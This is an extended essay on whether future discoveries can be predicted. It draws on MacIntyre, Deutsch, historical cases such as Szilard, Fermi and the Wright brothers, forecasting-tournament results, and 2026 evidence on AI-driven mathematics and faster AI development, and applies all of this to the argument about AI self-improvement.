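The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retells a story of Popper's in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Old Stone Age, a man predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. The man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then stops because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concludes that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is incoherent.

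Suppose that before the wheel is invented, a man tells his companion, "Within ten years, someone will find an easier way to move heavy stones." The companion can understand this without knowing what a wheel is, and ten years later they can both check whether it has come true. The prediction gives a specification, meaning the job a future idea will do, but not the idea's content, which is the wheel itself. Popper and MacIntyre show that nobody can predict the content of a new idea without already having the idea, but this leaves open whether people can predict that some idea will meet a specification, roughly when that will happen, or how fast ideas of that kind will arrive.

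They also give no one a reason to believe such predictions. The man in the story would need evidence, perhaps that his people had recently started using sledges and then log rollers. Mises Wire mentions that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build it. MacIntyre would ask whether they had good grounds or were lucky, because he is interested only in rationally grounded prediction. He does not count Jules Verne's submarines as an example.

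MacIntyre also limits his claim to *radically* new concepts. A flying machine does not qualify, he says, because anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can put the two together. This exception could cover much of AI research. The Transformer, for example, was built around attention, a technique that translation programs already used. If the next important architecture also combines existing parts, people might be able to foresee some of its content as well as its specification.

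There is no sharp line between specifying what a discovery would do and describing the discovery itself. The specification "something round that turns under the load" already describes most of the wheel. Some discoveries also do things nobody had thought to want, so no earlier specification would have identified them. But the self-improvement argument mostly depends on progress at familiar tasks, such as training a model with less computing power or learning from fewer examples, and it does not matter which ideas produce that progress.

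MacIntyre also argues from mathematical logic. He imagines a program that predicts which unproved formulas mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. It would need a procedure for identifying formulas that are provable but not yet proved. The logician Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can decide, for every formula in a system rich enough to express arithmetic, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre infers that the future of mathematics is unpredictable as a matter of logic. But he requires the program to identify only some of the formulas, and Church's theorem does not rule out a program that is right about some of them, or right most of the time.

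MacIntyre says that people can explain how often some types of discovery occur in a given period, even though they cannot say in advance what the discoveries will be. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a study guide to MacIntyre's book, lists statistical regularities among the things he thinks people can still predict.

### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch would not accept that specifications are much safer. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he distinguishes prediction, which draws conclusions from good explanations, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He calls an explanation good when people cannot easily change it and still account for the facts. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars because they have a good explanation of it. Deutsch told Walker in *Against Bayesianism* that even this prediction assumes that nobody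 will learn how to move the planet and decide to do it.

Deutsch's main example is a person in 1900 trying to predict how the world would produce energy. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could be a source of power. The idea of nuclear power would not have occurred to her, so she could not even have judged it unlikely. Deutsch adds that she could still have gone wrong if someone had somehow told her about it. She might have concluded that carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere, because she could not have foreseen that an environmental movement would stigmatise nuclear energy. So even someone who correctly predicts a discovery may be wrong about its effects.

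Popper argues in his preface that the course of history cannot be predicted, and Deutsch extends this claim to probabilities. In a passage that Zender quotes, Deutsch writes that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" where new knowledge will make a significant difference. *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, a forum summary of one of his talks, explains that people do not know the possible outcomes, the steps leading to them or the options they will have along the way. If Deutsch is right, the stronger reading of premise 2 is true, and nobody can even say how likely it is that some idea will do a given job.

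But a forecaster does not always need a list of possible outcomes. She can ask how likely it is that somebody will meet a given specification by 2040 without knowing what the idea would be, because "somebody will" and "nobody will" cover every possibility, including those nobody has imagined. Deutsch could reply that she has no evidence, because any evidence comes from a time before the idea existed. The amount of evidence she has varies a great deal between cases.

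### A curve that outlasted its methods

In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on the most economical computer chip had been doubling every year, and he predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Roughly that rate held for decades, during which manufacturers changed their techniques many times. For instance, they replaced flat transistors with upright ones and began printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Moore had predicted the rate of improvement without predicting these techniques.

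Deutsch would say a pattern in past data is never a good enough reason to expect more of the same. The chip industry provides evidence for his side too. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, also rose quickly for decades, but it slowed sharply in the mid-2000s because faster chips became too hot. Someone who extended both trends from 2000 would have been about right on the first but badly wrong on clock speed. An engineer who understood heat had a better chance of predicting which trend would last than someone who had only two lines on a graph. This suggests Deutsch is right to ask for an explanation, but the explanation can be about heat, money and the number of engineers, without describing the missing ideas.

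Moore's curve was also partly a plan, because chip companies treated it as a schedule and spent what they needed to keep up with it, including on the eighteenfold increase in researchers that Bloom and colleagues measured. So the forecast is best understood as saying that costs will keep falling at about this rate if the industry keeps increasing its effort. Popper explicitly allowed conditional predictions like this. Forecasts can also undermine themselves. McDonough thinks Marx's did, because capitalists could read about the faults in their system and correct them. AI companies have read the arguments about self-improvement, and some are spending heavily to make it happen.

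### Problems that nature has solved

People knew from birds that heavy objects could fly long before anyone could build one that did. A natural example like this is an existence proof, which shows that a solution exists and can also show roughly what resources it needs. The human brain can learn from a few examples while using about 20 watts, so such learning does not in principle require a data centre.

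An existence proof provides almost no information about timing. People had always been able to watch birds, but the first powered aeroplane did not fly until 1903. The eventual solution may also have little in common with the natural one. Aeroplanes, for example, do not flap their wings. Inventors therefore have more than one way to succeed, which makes a prediction of success safer, but the natural example may not help them much.

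The example also has to match the specification. The Sun shows that fusing hydrogen releases energy, but it holds its fuel together with the gravity of its enormous mass, which no reactor on Earth can copy. Physicists who have worked on fusion power since the middle of the twentieth century knew from the start that the reaction worked, but they needed another way to confine the fuel in a power station.

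The human brain is much better evidence for some parts of the self-improvement argument than for others. Because human researchers exist, we know that a physical system can do AI research as well as they do. A machine that did the same work faster, or in a million copies, would differ from them only in speed and number, so their existence is some evidence that such a machine is possible too. But nothing in nature has designed a series of successors, each far more intelligent than the last. For that part of Good's argument, people have to rely on theory and on what they can learn from the early rounds of self-improvement.

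### Goals that may be impossible

For more than two thousand years, mathematicians tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass. The goal was precisely defined, and many talented people worked on it. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that no such construction exists. A clear goal and much effort are not enough to justify predicting success if the goal might be impossible.

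An existence proof is valuable because doubt about whether a solution exists limits the chance of finding one, however many groups try. Suppose that ten research groups take independent approaches to a problem, and that each has a 20% chance of solving it if a solution exists. If a solution is known to exist, the chance that at least one group succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, even though each group will probably fail. If there is instead a 50% chance that no solution exists, the chance of success falls to about 45%. Twenty groups would raise it only to 49%, and no number of groups could raise it above 50%.

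Ageing is a less clear case, and Deutsch has had to apply his own distinction to it. Walker said to him that *The Beginning of Infinity* talks of humans achieving immortality within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch could not remember the wording, but he said that if he had given a date, that was a prophecy and he was wrong to make it. He defended the more modest position that he knows of nothing in biology that sets a fixed limit on human life, that most microorganisms have no such limit, and that the processes that kill people are physical faults we could repair if we knew how. But he allowed that there might be "some deep reason yet to be discovered" why it cannot be done.

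Microorganisms are a weak existence proof for people, who have to preserve a particular brain as well as keep their cells dividing. Still, Deutsch's reasoning is sensible, and it looks a lot like a forecast about a specification. He told Walker that "I expect this to happen" is acceptable if it expresses a personal conjecture. Most people who forecast AI progress could describe their forecasts the same way. The remaining disagreement is about whether they may attach a date or a probability to such a conjecture.

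### Predicting the end without the path

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, separate "hard calls" from "easy calls". They argue that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the route to them is not, because "we know where almost all paths lead". Quirk quotes their examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* A person who buys one lottery ticket can be almost certain of losing, though nobody can predict which numbers will be drawn. An ice cube put into hot water will melt, though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later.

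Yudkowsky's older example, in *Belief in Intelligence*, is a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and an ordinary grandmaster. An amateur watching the game would try to guess the best move for whoever was playing, so his guess would be the same for either player. His belief that Kasparov is stronger therefore helps him predict who will win, but not any particular move.

Chess ratings turn this into a calculation. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated *d* points above her opponent should score on average

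1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. The formula contains nothing about openings or tactics. Strong players find new ideas at the board, which nobody could have described beforehand, and the forecast works anyway. So it is false that an outcome becomes unpredictable whenever it depends on ideas that nobody has had yet.

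A defender of Deutsch can answer that these are small ideas within fixed rules. A more serious difficulty is that the chess forecast depends on a lot of prior knowledge. The stronger player exists, her rating comes from earlier games, and everyone agrees on what winning means. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice who cannot imagine a chess program's moves still knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. In the self-improvement argument, people disagree about whether the stronger player will exist at all, and someone who says "a superintelligence would find a way" has assumed that it will.

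Yudkowsky and Soares make their easy call about what would happen *if* somebody built a superintelligence. Even if they are right, they need separate evidence that anybody will find the ideas needed to build it. Some critics do not accept even the conditional claim. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book lacks the evidence its title would lead a reader to expect. They work at Mechanize, an AI company, and wrote the piece in reply to people who say their work will destroy the world.

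The comparison with chess works best for the incremental version of the argument, because AI companies already employ people who find efficiency gains, the cost of reaching a given test score is a fairly clear measure of success, and there are years of past results. The comparison is much weaker for a new paradigm, where the forecaster has a specification and, for part of it, the example of the brain, but few past cases to learn from. The ice cube is a poor comparison for either version. Physicists can show that nearly every arrangement of its molecules is a melted one, but nobody has shown that nearly every path of AI research leads to an intelligence explosion.

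### Forecasts that no breakthrough will come

If nobody can know what future science will contain, then nobody can rule out breakthroughs. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson wrote that scientists had already discovered the more important fundamental laws, and that the chance of new discoveries replacing them was "exceedingly remote". By 1905 physicists had introduced both quantum theory and special relativity. Deutsch cites Michelson's claim as an example of prophecy, the same mistake he finds in confident predictions of success.

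A prediction that no idea will ever do a job can be harder to support than a prediction that some idea will. One such idea is enough to make the positive prediction true, but supporting the negative one requires ruling out every possible idea, including those nobody can describe.

Some critics of AI still draw a confident negative conclusion from Deutsch's philosophy. The forum essay *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* adopts his view that people are "universal explainers", able to create explanations that were not contained in past data. It argues that language models only remix their training data, and that nobody can program real creativity until we understand how humans create explanatory knowledge. This is itself a prediction about how future discoveries must happen. Evolution produced human creativity without understanding anything, so understanding is not always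 necessary. The essay's defenders could reply that evolution needed a vast number of organisms and a very long time, and that developers cannot search on that scale. That is a reasonable argument, but it depends on how much searching is needed rather than on the unpredictability of knowledge.

Confident forecasts that something won't happen are sometimes justified. Physicists can say that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine, because well-tested laws rule it out. Thorstad's argument that research gets harder is much less certain, but it similarly rests on a mechanism and evidence, and it doesn't need premise 2.

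A critic could also forecast, for example, that no new paradigm will appear in the next twelve months. She might well be right, because new paradigms have been rare. But her forecast would be based on the past frequency of discoveries, so she could not consistently object when someone else uses past efficiency gains to predict more of them.

If she takes Deutsch's ban on probabilities seriously, she has to give up her own estimates as well as her opponent's. "Low confidence" in step 4 can then mean only that she does not know.

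## What past breakthroughs show about foresight

Scientists and inventors have often predicted what people would or would not discover, so Premise 2 can be compared with history. In the most quoted example, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. Within weeks, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, counts five years from that idea to the discovery of fission (the splitting of a heavy nucleus), nine to the first reactor and twelve to the bomb.

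### Rutherford and Szilard

Rutherford's "moonshine" remark was more sensible than it sounds. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), Nature's account of his talk, places it directly after a passage about firing intense streams of particles at atoms. Nearly all the particles in such a beam miss the nuclei, so the beam uses far more energy than the few hits release. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) compares getting power this way to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN, and calls Rutherford's dismissal perfectly reasonable. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he knew how much energy the nucleus held and feared its release.

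But a biography quoted in the notes to Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, reports that Rutherford added that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially valuable. If he said this, he took a good argument against the one method he knew and applied it to every method, including those nobody had thought of.

Szilard read about the speech in the newspapers and thought about it as he walked around London. While crossing Southampton Row, he realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would keep reacting by itself. *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, dates this idea to the day after the speech, while the BBC's *A Point of View* puts it in early October. Szilard could describe what the element had to do, but he did not know which element would do it or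 how to look for it. He still had good physical reasons for taking the idea seriously. This is a counterexample to premise 2 if the premise means that nobody can foresee what an undiscovered thing might do.

Szilard's next five years are less encouraging. In 1934 he applied for a patent, which he assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The application mentioned uranium as an element that could release energy by breaking up, but his first candidate was beryllium, which seemed able to do the same only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He wanted to test all 92 elements and needed £2,000, which the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise. Also in 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and almost certainly split it, but they thought they had made new, heavier elements.

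Szilard had foreseen more than almost any other physicist, but on 21 December 1938, after experiments on indium had also failed, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. Sixteen days later Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the discovery he had been waiting for, evidence that neutrons split uranium. Szilard cancelled his letter by telegram.

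### Fermi's ten per cent

Szilard saw at once that uranium might give off neutrons when it split, and he wanted physicists to keep this secret from Germany. In early 1939 he asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to talk to Fermi. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When asked why, he said there was only a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could be made. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

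On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons and found them in an afternoon. Fermi found them too in his own experiment, and in December 1942 he led the team that ran the first reactor.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, retells this story for readers worried about AI. One event cannot show that Fermi's 10% was the wrong number, though the story is often taken to show that a great physicist was badly wrong about his own field. Someone who gives 10% to each of ten possibilities should expect one of them to happen. The result was five times as likely under a forecast of 50% as under Fermi's 10%, which is some evidence against his estimate, but not a great deal.

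Experiments that spring convinced Fermi and Szilard, too optimistically, that uranium in ordinary water would sustain a chain reaction. The physicist George Placzek visited and showed them why they were wrong, and Szilard turned to graphite, which worked.

### The Wright brothers' forecasts

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers did it themselves. Wilbur told this story as an example of his own poor foresight, and quotation sites such as Quotewise and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)* still repeat it. The number is uncertain, because Wilbur elsewhere recalled predicting that it would not happen in their lifetime, and Orville later remembered him saying a thousand years. Yudkowsky has used this story and one about Fermi to argue that people will get no clear warning before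 advanced AI arrives.

Wilbur had reasons to be gloomy. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, the brothers calculated that their 1900 glider would carry a pilot in a wind of about 21 miles an hour with its wings tilted by three degrees, but it needed more than 25 miles an hour and a tilt of almost twenty degrees. A larger glider also disappointed them in 1901. They then worked out that a constant in the standard formula for lift, in use since the eighteenth century, was about 50% too high, and they built a small wind tunnel to make their own measurements. Their next glider flew well. Wilbur, like Szilard with beryllium, had misjudged how close he was partly because he relied on a published number that was wrong.

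Wilbur was better at predicting the engine. When the brothers started, no engine was both light and powerful enough, but he expected one to be available when they needed it because car makers were working hard on the problem. He was roughly right, although the brothers and their mechanic had to build it themselves. He was predicting that an engine would meet a specification, and he based this on how much effort other people were making.

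Wilbur said that his mistake had made him avoid all predictions, but in a letter of 1 January 1908, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he maintained that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He added that three rivals working in France had predicted two years earlier that aviators there would surpass the Wrights within three months. Less than two weeks later, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris, and in 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. The three rivals had been too optimistic, but Wilbur had been too pessimistic unless aviators in France had learned so much from reports of his machines that their success was not independent.

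### Clarke's two failures

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided mistakes like these into two kinds. A **failure of nerve** happens when someone has the relevant facts but will not accept what follows from them. One of Clarke's examples is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued shortly before the Wrights' first flight that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could make a practical flying machine.

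A **failure of imagination** happens when someone reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for an important undiscovered one. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people would never learn what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, scientists were working it out from starlight. Clarke also counts Rutherford as an example.

Defenders of the self-improvement argument accuse their critics of assuming that the known methods are the only ones, which Clarke would call a failure of imagination. But Clarke's scheme is more useful for describing old mistakes than for avoiding new ones, because a forecaster who is told to allow for undiscovered facts still does not know whether they will help or hinder. The scheme also covers only forecasters who were too pessimistic, and many have been too optimistic.

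### Breakthroughs that came late or not at all

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In 2022 an experiment in California became the first to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel. Running the lasers took about a hundred times as much electrical energy as the reaction released, and no commercial power station runs on fusion.

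Molecular manufacturing is harder to judge. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that would build almost anything by putting molecules together in precise positions. Forty years later, nobody has built such a general-purpose machine. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that these machines could not work, and Drexler disagreed. It is unclear whether this breakthrough is late or impossible.

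AI researchers have also misjudged when breakthroughs would come. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. These men were among the field's leading experts. They were right that computers would master chess and prove theorems, but they greatly underestimated how long it would take.

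Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They reported in 2012 that more than a third of the predictions put it about 15 to 25 years away, no matter when people made them. This suggests that many forecasters had little evidence about timing and chose a date that felt close enough to be interesting.

Experts can also misjudge which of several problems is hardest. In a lecture around 1920, the mathematician David Hilbert reportedly told his audience that he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that the youngest of them might see one of Fermat's last theorem, and that none of them would see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental (not the solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients). Mathematicians proved the 2^√2 result in 1930 and Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, when the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved.

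### Why lists of mistakes prove little

A list of famous misjudgements cannot show whether experts who dismiss an idea are usually right or usually wrong, because it leaves out the dismissals that were correct. Suppose that eminent scientists dismiss 500 proposed inventions and 490 of these never work. The scientists were right 98% of the time, but the list will include only the other ten cases. The list would be the same if they had dismissed only twelve inventions and been wrong about ten of them.

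This is selection by outcome, or choosing cases because of how they turned out. It can happen without dishonesty, because correct dismissals are usually too dull to repeat. In 1955 Alex Lewyt, who ran a vacuum cleaner company, said that nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners would probably be a reality within ten years. Many people must have thought this was silly, but nobody collects their remarks.

Critics of AI also choose cases by their outcome when they list the broken promises of the 1950s and 1960s. Such a list shows that AI experts can be far too optimistic, just as the stories of Rutherford and Wright show that experts can be too pessimistic. Finding out how often either happens requires cases chosen without regard to outcome.

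### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, came closer to doing this. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the group's study of 38 technological trends, such as the height of the tallest structures and the power of explosives. The group extrapolated each trend and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each advance equaled. It called a jump large if it equaled more than a century of progress, and robust if it clearly fell outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

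Ten events produced large, robust jumps. One was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. Another was a new family of superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductors that worked at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, but in 1987 researchers found one that worked at more than 90.

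About a third of the trends had at least one such jump. On average, a trend had one every thousand years or so, which would give it about a 1% chance in any decade. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Large jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the study.

A jump in a trend does not always surprise people who know the field. AI Impacts (2015) calculates that the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, put military transport 351 years ahead of its earlier trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but they set no records for crossing the ocean until they could fly far enough to cross it. All their earlier gains in speed then showed up at once. Grace thinks that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted a similar jump in 1957, when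 the Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile. A forecaster who followed only ships or only bombers would have missed both jumps.

Important discoveries can also have little visible effect on a trend. The group found no jump from penicillin in its figures on syphilis. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that helped start the current AI boom, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition. Progress in computer chess was even smoother. Two AI trends are too few to support a general rule, but AlexNet shows that a new paradigm can have an early success without a large jump in the trend.

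Grace noticed that fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore be a sign that more fast progress is coming, which would matter for self-improvement if the pattern holds. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

### How forecasters did on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tested forecasts about AI more directly. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines predictions that 169 people made between June and October 2022. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The organisers had written the questions in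 advance, so nobody could leave out the ones that forecasters got wrong.

Both groups of forecasters underestimated AI progress. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to AI's actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

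| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four mistakes are related, since anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have made all of them. Even so, the superforecasters on average gave what happened less than a 10% chance.

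On climate technology, the same people were too optimistic. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups did about equally well.

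Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming that the current trend would continue. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy, but only to about the level of extending the trend at best. This modestly supports forecasting AI progress from measured trends. However, the questions looked only a few years ahead, and many were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, which favors simple rules. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks, so the results don't show whose opinion about an intelligence explosion to trust.

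People who thought about AI full time were not much better at predicting how AI would do at the Olympiad. In early 2022, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had been arguing about how suddenly AI would improve, published their estimates of the chance that AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano's was about 8% and Yudkowsky's was at least 16%.

Forecasts about research mathematics were further off. In late 2023 Grace and others surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who typically thought AI would need more than two decades to have an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics. AI systems solved one in 2026. The researchers knew exactly what such a result would look like and had watched language models improve for several years, but they still expected it far too late, whereas Simon and Newell had expected progress far too soon.

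### Announced goals

Goals that people announced in the past are a better historical comparison for the discoveries that self-improvement needs than famous surprises are. Announced goals were recorded before anyone knew the outcome, so they include failures as well as successes.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked a panel of experts to check the list and reported in 2002 that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Kahn and Wiener had good reason to expect steady progress in those fields, because the cost of computing was already falling quickly.

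Automating AI research is also an announced goal, and it falls in the field where Kahn and Wiener did best. This is some reason to take it seriously, especially if familiar kinds of improvement are enough to achieve it. If it requires a new paradigm, it may be more like fusion, where people had a clear specification and decades of funding but still lacked a method that worked well enough. Lists of goals also leave out discoveries that nobody was aiming for, and reaching a goal on time may not have the expected consequences. Kahn and Wiener's record is therefore better evidence about whether companies will automate AI research than about whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

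## Whether AI systems can make the discoveries

Premise 3 of the objection is that nobody has shown that AI systems can make the discoveries self-improvement requires. This premise was easy to defend in the spring of 2026. By December, AI systems had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. During the same months, researchers asked AI agents to invent a training method and to write publishable papers, and the agents failed at both.

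Much of the disagreement about these results is over how easily people can check the work. A verifiable task is one whose result a computer can check easily and automatically, such as making a program run faster. Open-ended research also involves choosing the question, deciding what counts as evidence and knowing when to give up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that AI has improved unevenly because developers can use reinforcement learning where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but find it harder to use for tasks such as choosing a new research direction.

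### Proofs of long-open problems

The logic problem 3-SAT asks whether a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false statements, can all hold at once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method of solving it needs time that grows exponentially with the number of statements, and computer scientists had assumed this in proving many other results. In October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a proof checked by the program Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also posted a refutation, and said an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm with no human input.

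In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that about a month earlier, an AI system solved another of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to each problem.

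If premise 3 means that AI cannot discover anything new and important, it is now false, because AI has solved problems that leading experts had failed to solve for decades. Some critics will reply that the proofs only combine known techniques, but so do many admired human proofs, and the Transformer largely did too.

However, people had stated all of these problems precisely before any AI system worked on them. Patel quotes Ord's observation that there is very little evidence so far of AI asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields of mathematics. A proof can also be important without being useful for building AI. For example, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns how the difficulty of 3-SAT grows as the problem size increases without limit, so it does not by itself make any training run cheaper.

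### Where discovery has sped up

Announcements of impressive results do not show whether a field as a whole is moving faster. METR's August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* looks for changes in the overall rate of discovery, whether the discoveries were made by people or AI. It treats January 2026 as the point when an effect of AI might appear. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

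| Field | Measure | Earlier figure | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Reported in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Software flaws | Reported in the browser Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Mathematics | New combinatorics papers a month | 368 on average in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Optimisation | Fastest training of a small image recogniser | 2.59 seconds | about 2.0 seconds |
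| Optimisation | Strength gained by the chess program Stockfish | about 50 rating points a year | no sign of acceleration |

The discovery of software flaws accelerated sharply, but the number that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly. Mathematics probably accelerated too, but the evidence was weak because papers are a poor measure of discoveries. That year, AI had helped to solve only three problems from several established lists of open problems, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR found no clear acceleration in seven public data series on algorithms. An AI system set the image-recognition record in the table, but people had made improvements of that size before.

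This last result matters most for self-improvement, because making algorithms more efficient is close to what the loop requires. It is also puzzling, because these tasks are verifiable and METR cites a research group's report in January that a simple AI method beat the best known result on all five optimisation problems it tried, at trivial expense.

METR suggests several reasons why the fields might differ. People have spent heavily on using AI to find software flaws, so more spending on optimisation might produce a similar jump. Current models may be worse at optimisation than at finding flaws, either because developers trained them less for it or because good solutions are harder to find. Some apparent differences could come from poor records. AI companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret. OpenAI, for instance, said its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped make text generation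 over 15% more efficient, an improvement that would not show up in a public contest.

If models are bad at optimisation, premise 3 is well supported for the discoveries that matter most. But if companies are hiding their results, the public record provides little evidence about the premise.

The comparison is also out of date for mathematics. METR's note still lists the Riemann hypothesis as open and predates the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by two months. "Somewhat" faster was a reasonable description of mathematics in August but looks too cautious now. Public optimisation may also have changed since then.

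### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR looked for undisclosed progress at one company, Anthropic. Between mid-August and late October 2026, a METR team equivalent to two or three people working full time interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

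The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' are. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

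METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, although factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

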